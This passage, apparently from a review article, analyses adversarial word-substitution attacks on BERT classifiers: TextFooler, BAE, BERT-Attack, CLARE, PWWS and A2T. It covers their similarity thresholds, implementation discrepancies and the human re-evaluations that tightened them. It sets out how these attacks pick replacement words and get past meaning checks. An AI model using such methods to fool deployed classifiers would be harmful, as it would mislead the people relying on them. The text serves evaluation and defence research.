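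Jin and colleagues measured what the sentence test contributes by running the attack on BERT with and without it:

| Dataset | Accuracy after attack, without the test | With the test | Average similarity, without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 6.2% | 11.5% | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| IMDB | 11.2% | 13.6% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| SNLI | 3.6% | 4.0% | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| MultiNLI | 7.9% | 9.6% | 0.56 | 0.57 |

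On the film reviews, the test blocks some attacks and raises the average similarity. On entailment, it barely changes the similarity. Jin and colleagues attribute this to USE being less sensitive to changes of meaning in short sentences, but their own results fit that poorly. The attack changed a similar share of words in MR and SNLI, yet the average similarity was 0.65 on MR and only 0.45 on SNLI, so the score seems to move more in short texts. The exemption for short texts is a simpler explanation, because most SNLI texts never faced the test if the program counted only the words of the hypothesis.

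The human evaluation used MR, which has the shortest texts of the five classification datasets, and SNLI, which has the shorter texts of the two entailment datasets. The sentence threshold therefore had the least effect on the texts the judges saw, so their scores provide little evidence of how well a USE threshold preserves meaning in longer texts.

### Nouns for verbs, and the words that may not change

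The paper describes a strict check that requires the new word to have the same part-of-speech tag as the old one. TextAttack's version lets nouns and verbs replace each other, and a comment beside the setting describes this as part of the attack. Many English words, such as "film" and "plot", can be either, so a strict check would reject a good substitute whenever the tagger mislabeled a word. But the looser rule also accepts swaps that make the sentence ungrammatical. Jin and colleagues say "is biking" became "is motorcycle" because "biking" can be a noun or a verb. That replacement passes TextAttack's check even if the tagger labels both words correctly.

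Because the tags are coarse, the check also misses errors in number and verb form. In one SNLI example, "The boys are in band uniforms" became "The boys are in band garment", with a singular noun where the sentence needs a plural. Replacing "shows" with "testify" keeps a verb in place but loses the "-s" ending. The check can even miss a change in part of speech. With the sentence-similarity test switched off, the attack changed "very expressive" to "very diction", replacing an adjective with a noun. The tagger probably labelled "diction" as an adjective because taggers use a word's position as evidence, and the word after "very" is usually an adjective or adverb.

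The stopword list prevents the attack from replacing most grammatical words that carry negation, including "not", "no", "never", "none", "nothing", "neither", "without" and contractions such as "didn't" and "won't". The attack therefore can't turn "not funny" into praise by replacing "not". Jin and colleagues assembled the list from two standard language-processing libraries, and TextAttack reproduces it in full.

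The stopword list omits "hardly", "barely", "rarely" and "seldom". The attack can't replace "never" in "the plot never drags", but it may replace "hardly" in "the plot hardly drags". It can also replace verbs such as "fails" and "lacks", and all the adjectives that express a reviewer's verdict. This is unavoidable to some extent, because an attack that couldn't change any word that affects the verdict would have few useful words left to replace. The list also isn't a careful inventory of grammatical words, since it includes "empty" and "hundred" but leaves out "do", "have" and "will".

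### How small steps add up

Jin and colleagues write that they compare the altered text with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with a running version that already contains the earlier replacements. The test is Sim(X′, X_adv) > ε, where X_adv is the running version. The original text X appears only in the later step that chooses among successful candidates. Jin and colleagues kept the similarity test in this form in the version they published at AAAI in 2020.

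TextAttack follows the pseudocode, comparing each version of the text with the one before. Its *Sentence Encoder Class* compares with the original by default, but TextAttack's implementation of TextFooler explicitly turns that off. TextAttack's developers had studied TextFooler's released code closely enough to find the missing π, so this setting is good evidence that the released code also compared each version with the one before.

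If so, the attack doesn't enforce the paper's own definition of a valid example, which requires the finished text to be similar to the original. Suppose three replacements each move the sentence vector by 0.5 radians (a cosine of 0.878), the most the test allows. By the triangle inequality, the finished text can be up to 1.5 radians from the original, which is almost a right angle and gives a cosine of about 0.07.

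All three steps would have to move in exactly the same direction to reach that limit, which is unlikely in a space of 512 dimensions. In a more moderate case, each step turns at a right angle to the path from the original to the current version. The cosines multiply, so three steps give a cosine of 0.878³, or about 0.68.

| Replacements | Largest possible angle from the original | Cosine at that angle | Cosine with right-angle turns |
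|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 radians (29°) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.0 radians (57°) | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 1.5 radians (86°) | 0.07 | 0.68 |

Even the moderate case fails if the attacker applies the test to the whole change. Three replacements is typical, since 16.7% of a 20-word MR sentence is about three words.

An attack might start with the invented sentence "In every scene she shares with her father, the lead gives a striking, natural and moving performance" and replace "striking" with "startling", then "natural" with "plain", then "moving" with "disturbing". Each new word is close in some sense to the one it replaces. But at the third step, both versions being compared already contain "startling" and "plain", so the test measures only the change from "moving" to "disturbing". A reader who compares the first version with the last finds that most of the praise has gone.

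The 15-word window limits this effect to replacements that are close together. If two changed words are far apart, the window around the second contains only original text, so comparing it with the previous version is the same as comparing it with the original. In a text of exactly 15 words, the window always covers the whole text, so the figures in the table apply directly.

The average similarities that Jin and colleagues report may reflect this drift, but they are hard to interpret. On AG news, the finished texts had an average USE similarity of 0.57 to the originals. If that is a cosine, as the paper's wording suggests, the angle is about 55 degrees, nearly twice the limit for a single step. If the program used its faulty formula for the averages too, the angle is 0.43 radians, or about 25 degrees, which is within the limit. On SNLI, the average of 0.45 is beyond the limit either way,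 at about 63 or 32 degrees. Drift or the exemption for short texts could explain this.

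## BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE: words chosen by a language model, and thresholds that differ from paper to paper

The genetic attack and TextFooler look up a word's neighbours in a fixed set of vectors, so "poor" has the same neighbours whether a sentence is about bad service or a family without money. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) points out that this can lead to "broke" as a replacement for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". BAE and two other attacks from the same year, BERT-Attack and CLARE, instead take candidates from a masked language model. The model uses the surrounding sentence, so its suggestions usually fit. But none of the three attacks requires the new word to be similar to the old one. They rely on a sentence encoder to check similarity, with a threshold that varies from one paper to the next and sometimes between a paper and its code.

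### Masking a word or leaving it visible

BAE masks the word to be replaced and uses BERT to predict candidates from the surrounding text. Because BERT doesn't see the original word, it may turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad", as Garg and Ramakrishnan, who proposed BAE, warn. In a long, favourable review, the other sentences may make "excellent" more likely than "bad", but a short sentence on its own lacks that context.

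BERT-Attack leaves the word to be replaced visible while BERT generates candidates. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, explain why with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attacker hides "cat", the remaining words give BERT no basis for ranking "cat" above "dog". If "cat" stays visible, BERT can still rank words for that position, because its training included predicting some words that were left in place. The visible word influences the ranking, so the candidates should be closer to it in meaning.

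Leaving words visible also takes less computation, since BERT can rank candidates for every position in a single pass, whereas masking takes a pass for each word. The disadvantage is that BERT ranks all the candidates using the original text, so by the third replacement, the attack may be using words chosen to fit a context that earlier replacements have changed.

Neither method solves the antonym problem that counter-fitting was meant to fix. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) later found that very few of the candidates from either method were true synonyms.

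### BAE: replacing and inserting words

BAE ranks words by importance as TextFooler does. For each word, it takes BERT's 50 most probable candidates, discards those with a different part of speech, and applies a USE similarity threshold that the paper gives as a cosine of 0.8. BAE can also insert a word beside an existing one. BAE-R only replaces words, BAE-I only inserts them, and BAE-R+I does both at the same position.

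On sentiment tasks, BAE also uses counter-fitted vectors to remove antonyms. This filter should stop "good" from becoming "bad", but it doesn't require the replacement to mean the same thing as the original word, and BAE doesn't use it on other tasks.

The table gives a BERT classifier's accuracy on four of the seven datasets, before and after each attack.

| Dataset | Before attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-R+I |
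|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (product reviews) | 96.0% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.3% | 30.7% | 44.1% | 19.2% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 97.0% | 69.5% | 77.2% | 58.5% |
| TREC (question types) | 97.6% | 42.8% | 37.2% | 20.2% |

BAE-R lowered BERT's accuracy less than TextFooler did on six of the seven datasets, so BAE's advantage over TextFooler on this classifier comes mostly from inserting words. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that BAE-R is weaker here because the BERT model that proposes the words and the classifier under attack started from the same parameters.

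Inserting words also keeps USE similarity high, because every original word remains. On all four sentiment datasets, texts altered by BAE-R+I had a higher average USE similarity to the originals than those altered by BAE-R. But three annotators who labelled altered texts from three datasets recognised the original sentiment less often after BAE-R+I (79% to 84% of the time) than after BAE-R (84% to 85%). Garg and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that this mismatch exposes a weakness in using USE to measure meaning.

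The annotators' accuracy was 90% to 96% on the unaltered texts, which was 6 to 10.5 points higher than on BAE-R's texts, and 79% to 83% on TextFooler's. The annotators also rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each text was to be an unaltered original. On two of the datasets, BAE-R averaged 3.9, TextFooler 3.2 and 3.4, and the originals about 4.3. These ratings are good evidence that BAE-R's texts read more naturally than TextFooler's. However, the annotators were not asked to compare an altered text with its original and judge whether the meaning had survived.

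### BERT-Attack: high success with few words changed

BERT-Attack measures a word's importance by masking it and seeing how far the classifier's score for the correct class falls. It then tries replacing each important word with BERT's top candidates. Like BAE, it filters out antonyms on sentiment tasks, but it has no part-of-speech test. If BERT's vocabulary stores a rare word in several pieces, the attack combines candidates for the pieces and ranks the combinations by perplexity. Having 48 candidates for each of three pieces gives 110,592 combinations, which helps explain a warning in TextAttack that its version of the attack is "super slow".

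Li, Ma and colleagues report these results for attacks on BERT. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies before and after the attack. The entailment row covers attacks on the hypothesis.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Average USE similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 95.6% | 5.1% | 95% | 4.1% | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 11.4% | 87% | 4.4% | 0.86 |
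| AG news | 94.2% | 10.6% | 89% | 15.4% | 0.63 |
| MultiNLI (entailment) | 85.1% | 7.9% | 91% | 8.8% | 0.55 |

BERT-Attack usually changed fewer words than TextFooler, but replacing even one word can change a sentence's meaning or make it unnatural. In the paper's examples, "Some rooms have balconies" became "Many rooms have balconies", and "I highly recommend it" became "I inordinately recommend it", which is still praise but odd English.

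Li, Ma and colleagues also varied the number of candidates per word. More candidates raised the success rate and lowered the USE similarity by less than 2%. They took this small drop as evidence that the extra candidates were all reasonable and consistent with the original meaning. The drop could also be small because one poor replacement barely changes the USE similarity of a long text. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the candidates are sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

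Li, Ma and colleagues had three annotators label 100 original and 100 altered texts from each of two datasets. On IMDB, the annotators' majority label was correct for 91% of the original reviews and 85% of the altered ones. On MultiNLI, it fell from 90% to 70%. They attribute the larger drop to the words that premises and hypotheses share, since changing one of these makes the pair harder to judge. This is plausible, but it also means that many of the classifier's supposed errors were on pairs that people could no longer label correctly.

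The annotators also gave a "semantic" score, which fell only from 3.9 for the original texts to 3.7 for the altered ones on MultiNLI, and from 4.1 to 3.9 on IMDB. This score can't simply measure how well an altered text preserves the original's meaning, because the originals would then have received full marks.

### CLARE: replacing, inserting and merging words

CLARE uses a small version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and always masks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, give it three actions. Replace swaps one word for another. Insert adds a word, as when "I recommend" becomes "I highly recommend". Merge replaces two neighbouring words with one, for example "New York" with "York". For each action, the candidates z must satisfy

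p(z | masked text) > k and sim(x, x_z) > ℓ,

where p is the language model's probability, x_z is the text with z filled in, and sim is the USE similarity. CLARE picks the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct class. It then keeps the most damaging action at each position and applies these in order of damage until the classifier makes a mistake.

CLARE tests every action separately on the original text before applying any of them. The paper describes no further similarity test on the combined result. Two insertions that are harmless separately could therefore change the meaning together, although CLARE typically changes only about three words in a news story.

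Li, Zhang and colleagues ran CLARE and two older attacks against BERT, and checked all three with the same kind of USE similarity test on the words around each change.

| Attack | Success on Yelp | Success on AG news | Success on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 77.0% | 56.1% | 59.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.8% | 63.4% | 82.7% |
| CLARE | 79.7% | 79.1% | — |

The CLARE paper also removed each of the attack's two tests in turn on AG News. Removing the USE test raised the success rate only from 79.1% to 82.4%, while removing the language-model test raised it to 95.7%. Without the language-model test, the attack drew 200 random vocabulary items for each set of candidates and kept those that passed the USE test. So the USE threshold alone let through enough random words to fool the classifier on almost every text. Most of the restriction in CLARE comes from the language model, which doesn't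 check meaning.

CLARE can change the meaning of a premise by inserting a single word. In one entailment pair, the premise describes a woman who snaps her fingers and says a word, "but nothing happened", and the hypothesis says that she became frustrated when the spell didn't work. CLARE changed the premise to "but nothing unexpected happened", which suggests that the spell may have worked. This difference in meaning justifies a change in the classifier's answer, even if its new answer, "contradiction", is too strong.

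In the human evaluation, judges saw an original news story with CLARE's and TextFooler's versions and were asked which version was closer in meaning. They chose CLARE in 56% of responses and TextFooler in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. This shows that CLARE did better than TextFooler, but not that it preserved the meaning, because a judge can prefer one of two texts when both have changed it. The instructions also told judges to ignore differences in names and numbers, so when CLARE changed "LOS ANGELES" to "Milwaukee NEXT" in a baseball report, the change of city didn't count.

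The judges assigned the correct topic to 68% of CLARE's texts, 70% of TextFooler's and 71% of the originals. CLARE therefore preserved the texts' labels well, but this is weak evidence that it preserved their meaning, because changing the city in a sports story changes what the story says without changing its topic.

### PWWS and A2T

PWWS, published by Ren and colleagues in 2019, takes candidate replacements from WordNet, a lexical database that lists the synonyms of each sense of a word. The attack combines the lists for all senses without checking which sense the text uses. "Recommend" can mean "express a good opinion of" or "push for", so "I highly recommend it" can become "I highly urge it". Chiang and Lee list no semantic or grammatical constraint for PWWS, and found that most of its replacements belonged to the wrong sense. In the collection of attacked AG News texts they examined,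 PWWS had succeeded against BERT 57% of the time.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to generate adversarial examples during training, so that the classifier could learn from them. This requires a fast attack, and they considered the usual sentence encoders too computationally demanding, so A2T uses DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT trained here to score sentence similarity. Its candidate words come from counter-fitted vectors or, in a second version, from BERT. TextAttack's code for A2T also limits the share of words changed to 10%, with an allowance for short texts.

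### The constraint sets side by side

Chiang and Lee give the fullest published comparison of these settings in an appendix. The table below starts from theirs and corrects it where it differs from the original papers or TextAttack's code. BERT-Attack and BAE have two rows each because TextAttack's reimplementations differ from what the attacks' authors told its developers. USE and DistilBERT thresholds are minimum similarities, and the angle is the widest that each threshold allows. TextFooler-Adjusted is a stricter version of TextFooler by Morris and colleagues.

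| Attack | Source of candidates | Word test | Sentence encoder, threshold and scale | Widest angle | Window | Compared with | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack | 8 counter-fitted neighbours | Distance of 0.5 (cosine 0.875 in the paper, 0.75 in TextAttack) | None | — | — | — | Language model ranks candidates |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | None | None | — | — | — | None |
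| TextFooler | 50 counter-fitted neighbours | Cosine 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in the code | USE, 0.841, angular | 29° | 15 words | Previous version | Part of speech, but nouns and verbs may swap |
| BERT-Attack, original | 48 BERT candidates, word visible | Antonym filter on sentiment tasks | USE, 0 to 0.7 depending on dataset, scale not stated | 46° to 90° if cosine | Whole text | Original, after the attack | None |
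| BERT-Attack, reimplemented | 48 BERT candidates | None | USE, 0.2, cosine | 78° | Whole text | Original | None |
| BAE-R, original | 50 BERT candidates, word masked | Antonym filter on sentiment tasks | USE, 0.8, on TextFooler's faulty scale | 11° | 15 words | Previous version | Part of speech |
| BAE-R, reimplemented | 50 BERT candidates | None | USE, 0.936, cosine | 21° | 15 words | Original | Part of speech, but nouns and verbs may swap |
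| CLARE | RoBERTa candidates with probability above 0.005, word masked | None | USE, 0.7, cosine | 46° | 15 words | Original | Language-model probability only |
| A2T | 20 counter-fitted neighbours or BERT candidates | Cosine 0.8 for neighbours | DistilBERT, 0.9, cosine | 26° | Whole text | Original | Part of speech |
| TextFooler-Adjusted | 50 counter-fitted neighbours | Cosine 0.9 | USE, 0.98, cosine | 11° | 15 words | Original | Part of speech (nouns and verbs may swap) and LanguageTool |

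The rows for PWWS and TextFooler-Adjusted, and CLARE's two thresholds, are based on Chiang and Lee, whose table has several errors elsewhere. It lists BERT-Attack as masking the word and BAE as leaving it visible, which is the wrong way round, and it omits BAE's part-of-speech test. It also describes TextFooler as comparing each text with the original, whereas TextAttack's code compares it with the previous version. For A2T, it lists a 15-word window that TextAttack's code doesn't set.

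The angle CLARE allows is uncertain, because Li, Zhang and colleagues call their score a cosine but also say that TextFooler uses the same similarity function. If their program reused TextFooler's code, which omits the division by π, a threshold of 0.7 would accept only angles up to 17 degrees.

Even correct angles can be compared only when they come from the same encoder. A2T's 26-degree threshold applies to the angle between DistilBERT vectors, and the angle between the same two sentences may be smaller or larger in USE.

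### BERT-Attack's threshold: 0.2 or 0.7

The BERT-Attack paper mentions a similarity threshold but doesn't give its value. TextAttack's developers asked for the value and quote the reply in their code. The threshold was between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB, and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MultiNLI. The developers chose 0.2 for every dataset because, they argued, an attacker couldn't work out the right threshold from the training data. The two figures in circulation, 0.2 and 0.7, are both correct, but 0.2 is the value in TextAttack's reimplementation and 0.7 is the top of the original range.

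If the original scores were cosines, the reimplementation's sentence test is looser than the original's on film reviews, accepting angles of up to 78 degrees instead of 46 to 66. With such a loose sentence test, no word test and no antonym filter, very little prevents the reimplementation from reversing a review's verdict.

The original also applied its threshold at a different stage. According to the same correspondence, Li, Ma and colleagues first generated all the altered texts and then removed those with low scores, so a text below the threshold counted as a failed attack. TextAttack applies the threshold during the search, so when a candidate fails, the attack can try another word and may still succeed. The same threshold can therefore give a higher success rate in TextAttack's version than in the original.

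### BAE's threshold: three tests from one number

BAE's paper gives a cosine threshold of 0.8, but Garg and Ramakrishnan's program was based on TextFooler's. TextAttack's developers concluded that it had inherited the missing π, so its test was

1 − θ ≥ 0.8, so θ ≤ 0.2 radians.

The intended limit of 0.2 radians is an angle of 11.5 degrees, with a cosine of 0.980. The developers correctly converted it to an angular similarity of 1 − 0.2/π = 0.936, but then set the program to treat 0.936 as a cosine. The angle whose cosine is 0.936 is about 0.36 radians, nearly twice the intended limit. This looks like a mistake, because TextAttack's USE test uses angular similarity by default, and keeping the default would have given the right result.

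| Version of BAE's test | Widest angle accepted | Lowest cosine accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of 0.8, as in the paper | 36.9° | 0.800 |
| 1 − θ of 0.8, as in the program | 11.5° | 0.980 |
| Cosine of 0.936, as in TextAttack | 20.6° | 0.936 |

For a single replacement, BAE's nominal threshold of 0.8 is about as strict as TextFooler-Adjusted's 0.98. But the BAE team told TextAttack's developers that BAE's program compared each text with the version just before the change, so three replacements close together could move a passage up to 34 degrees from the original. TextAttack compares each text with the original, which keeps the total limit for the same passage at 20.6 degrees. TextAttack is therefore looser than BAE's program on one replacement but can be stricter on several. Chiang and Lee's entry combines TextAttack's 0.936 threshold with the comparison used in BAE's program, a combination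 that neither program uses.

The handling of short texts makes more difference than any of this. According to the same correspondence, BAE lowered the threshold to 0.1 for texts shorter than the 15-word window, which almost always accepts the new text. Four of BAE's seven datasets have an average length below 15 words, including its Amazon and Yelp sentences, so the strict threshold didn't apply to much of the evaluation. It also wouldn't apply to the paper's own example of why BAE needs a sentence encoder, the four-word sentence "The food was good". TextAttack skips the test altogether for texts shorter than the window.

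### Success rates under different constraints

These differences are large enough to change the published results. Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler succeeded on 87% of AG news texts against BERT. The rate was 81% in the TextAttack collection that Chiang and Lee examined, and 56% when Li, Zhang and colleagues ran the attack. On MR, the rate was 87% in the original paper and 64% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's experiments, where the average USE similarity was 0.90 instead of 0.65. Factors other than the constraints may also have contributed. Li, Zhang and colleagues used texts of at most 100 words, and they kept the punctuation because they had found that removing it made the classifier easier to fool.

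The order of the attacks can also change. Li, Ma and colleagues reported a slightly higher result for BERT-Attack than for TextFooler on Yelp, 95% against 93%. Most of the TextFooler figures in their paper are identical to those Jin and colleagues had published, so the two attacks had probably faced different similarity tests. When Li, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of test for both, TextFooler scored higher, at 77% against 72%. Yet *Breaking BERT* (2025) still repeats that BERT-Attack outperforms existing attacks and preserves meaning, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes CLARE as having a high success rate and fluency compared with earlier methods.

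We therefore can't rank these attacks by success rates from separate papers. Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by giving every attack the same sentence test and plotting success against similarity as they varied the thresholds. CLARE did best. But TextFooler still had to pass its own word-vector and part-of-speech tests, which CLARE lacks, and similarity was again measured with USE.

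## The 2020 re-evaluation: thresholds set by human judgment

These attacks used similarity thresholds that were chosen by hand or left unexplained. In the 2020 paper that sorted constraints into four kinds, Morris and colleagues instead based their thresholds on human ratings. They had people rate the output of TextFooler and the genetic attack, used further ratings to set stricter thresholds, and ran TextFooler again under the new rules. On each of five datasets, its success rate fell from at least 85% to at most 15%.

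The 2020 re-evaluation examined TextFooler and the genetic attack because both had high reported success rates and their output seemed to contradict the claims that they preserved meaning and grammar. The TextFooler examples came from attacks on BERT using IMDB, Yelp and MR, and the genetic attack's examples came from attacks on an LSTM using IMDB.

### Asking about meaning instead of similarity

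Alzantot and colleagues and Jin and colleagues had asked raters how similar two texts were, which favours pairs that share most of their words. Morris and colleagues instead asked about the change itself, showing raters the original and altered texts side by side with the differing characters highlighted. Raters responded to the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 for "not sure".

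The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten workers rated each of 100 successful attacks. Morris and colleagues proposed that a change preserves meaning if its average rating is at least 4 ("agree").

TextFooler averaged 3.28 (3.41 on IMDB, 3.05 on Yelp and 3.37 on MR) and the genetic attack averaged 2.70. Jin and colleagues' judges had given TextFooler 0.91 for similarity on MR, on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, 3.37 converts to 0.59. Some of this gap must come from how the questions were worded, but the two studies also attacked different classifiers and gave raters different answer options. Nobody has asked the same raters both questions about the same texts, so we don't know how much the wording matters.

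Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler scored higher than the genetic attack because it uses a sentence encoder. That may be right, especially since TextFooler had the looser test on individual words. But the genetic attack also changes more words, which gives raters more to object to. In the original papers, it changed about 15% of the words in IMDB reviews, compared with 6% for TextFooler.

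The paper illustrates the problems with three altered sentences from MR (the first is shortened to its ending):

| Original | TextFooler's version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| … a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride. | … a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike. | Meaning |
| A grating, emaciated flick. | A grates, lanky flick. | Grammar |
| Great character interaction. | Gargantuan character interaction. | Looks altered |

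In the first example, the attack turned praise into mockery, so BERT's change from positive to negative was correct. The other two sentences are four and three words long, so TextFooler's sentence test would have skipped them if it worked the way TextAttack implements it.

The paper's appendix also lists ten attempts picked at random, and they are little better than these examples, which were chosen to make a point. In one, "always watchable yet hardly memorable" became "always watchable yet just memorable", which was possible because "hardly" was not on the stopword list. In another, a story "powerful enough" to leave the screen sizzling became "pompous enough".

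### Grammar errors and visible alterations

LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. The paper's abstract gives 38%, which matches the simple average of TextFooler's rates on five datasets. Those rates ranged from 20% on the short MultiNLI hypotheses to 61% on Yelp, where the texts are long and the attack changes more words.

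Many of the errors are ones people rarely make. Morris and colleagues list seven types that were at least ten times as common in the altered texts as in the originals. Across 3,115 examples, the total for these types rose from 67 to 1,054. Examples include "want to knew", "we wanting", "they does" and "i can't compares". Most of these are wrong verb forms. Another example, "it game like a readings", has a noun where the sentence needs a verb. TextFooler's part-of-speech test lets both kinds of error through.

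To test whether readers would notice the alterations, Morris and colleagues showed workers original and altered MR sentences in shuffled order and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 814 | 186 |
| Sentences altered by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

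Workers were wrong in 43% of their judgments on altered sentences, which is a fairly good result for the attack. But the originals already looked odd, because MR's text is all lowercase with spaces around the punctuation, and workers judged 19% of them to be altered. The alterations would probably be easier to spot in cleanly formatted text.

### How the ratings produced 0.9 and 0.98

Morris and colleagues set the word threshold first. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether, in general, replacing the first with the second preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the pairs by the cosine similarity of their counter-fitted vectors, in steps of 0.02, and plotted the average answer for each group. They then chose a minimum similarity of 0.9, which allows an angle of up to 26 degrees, compared with 60 degrees for the 0.5 threshold in TextFooler's code.

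The workers judged the words without seeing a sentence, so the threshold can't account for words with several senses. A rater might reasonably accept "pricey" for "dear", but the swap would ruin a letter that begins "dear homeowner". Workers also may not answer such questions carefully. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same wording in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, and many workers in their trial run agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning. The researchers then added an explanatory note and test questions with obvious answers. Morris and colleagues had no such test questions and recommended them for future surveys.

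To choose the sentence threshold, the researchers kept the word threshold at 0.9 and generated altered texts at minimum sentence similarities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Ten workers rated each of 100 texts at each setting, using the same statement about preserving meaning as before. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the altered texts preserved the original meaning.

Each batch included texts that passed its threshold easily. The average for the 0.98 batch therefore describes texts with a similarity of 0.98 or more, and those right at the limit may well have scored lower. The result also depends on the word threshold, because every text the raters saw that passed the 0.98 sentence test had also passed the 0.9 word test.

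### TextFooler-Adjusted

Morris and colleagues call the resulting attack TFAdjusted, and later papers often call it TextFooler-Adjusted. It keeps TextFooler's search and its 50 candidates per word but uses the new word and sentence thresholds. It also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds more errors than in the original.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
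| Attack success, TextFooler-Adjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | — | — |
| Meaning rating, TextFooler-Adjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | — | — |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Texts with added grammar errors, TextFooler-Adjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Workers' accuracy at spotting alterations, TextFooler | — | — | 69.2% | — | — |
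| Workers' accuracy at spotting alterations, TextFooler-Adjusted | — | — | 58.8% | — | — |

The success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points from TextFooler to TextFooler-Adjusted. TextFooler's rates on IMDB, Yelp and MR match, to the decimal, those calculated from the accuracies that Jin and colleagues published, so they probably come from the original program. The rates for TextFooler-Adjusted come from TextAttack, so the change of program could explain part of the fall. It can't explain a large part, because Morris and colleagues also ran the old constraints in TextAttack on MR and got a success rate of 91.1%, which makes the fall on MR even larger.

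The rate in the grammar row had to be zero because LanguageTool both filtered the texts and measured the result. Chiang and Lee later found that LanguageTool also misses many wrong verb forms. The altered texts did preserve meaning better, although the average score on Yelp stayed just below the required 4. That average may also come from few texts, since a success rate of 5.3% yields at most 53 altered reviews from 1,000.

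### Which constraint blocks the attack

Morris and colleagues then removed one constraint at a time from TextFooler-Adjusted and kept the other two:

| Constraint removed | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.3% |
| Grammar checker | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Sentence similarity | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% | 44.4% |
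| Word similarity | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 82.7% |

Removing the word test restored most of the attack's original success. On IMDB, the attack did slightly better than TextFooler had, although every text still had to pass a sentence threshold of 0.98 and a grammar check. Without the word test, the 0.98 threshold hardly hindered the attack on long reviews.

Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by at most two points, because texts that pass the two strict similarity tests contain few errors that LanguageTool can recognise. The checker would have rejected many examples from the original TextFooler attack, since half of them contained new errors.

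The removal test does not cover one other change. TextFooler's sentence test compares each version of the text with the previous one, which lets small changes add up, whereas Chiang and Lee list TextFooler-Adjusted as comparing with the original. Hauser and colleagues measured how much this matters. They attacked BERT with TextFooler under several settings, using Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words:

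| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Compared with | Success on AG news | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No sentence test | — | 88.8% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | Original | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | Original | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original | 7.5% | 11.1% |

The sentence test blocked almost nothing as TextFooler applied it. Comparing with the original text cut success by 60 points on AG news and 41 on Yelp with the same thresholds. Some of the fall that Morris and colleagues attribute to stricter thresholds may therefore come from this correction. The last row shows that an attack can lose most of its success at thresholds well below 0.9 and 0.98.

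### The search and the constraints, separated

TextFooler's apparent advantage over the genetic attack could come from its search or from its looser constraints. To find out which, Morris and colleagues ran both searches on MR under identical constraints, first with TextFooler's original constraints and then with the adjusted ones.

| | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Success under TextFooler's constraints | 91.1% | 95.0% |
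| Success under the adjusted constraints | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Average queries under TextFooler's constraints | 77 | 3,226 |
| Average queries under the adjusted constraints | 27 | 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded more often under both sets of constraints. The difference under the adjusted constraints is at most 14 texts in 1,000 and could be chance, but the 3.9-point difference under the looser constraints is less likely to be. Changing the constraints changed the success rate by about 80 percentage points, compared with at most four for changing the search.

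Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's apparent advantage came from looser constraints. The experiment rules out a better search as the explanation, at least on this dataset, but not differences between the classifiers, since the published rates for the older attack probably came from its own team's model. TextFooler's search is faster. It needed about a fortieth of the queries under its own constraints and less than a hundredth under the adjusted ones, which matters to an attacker who has to pay for each query or avoid attracting attention.

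### Training on the altered texts

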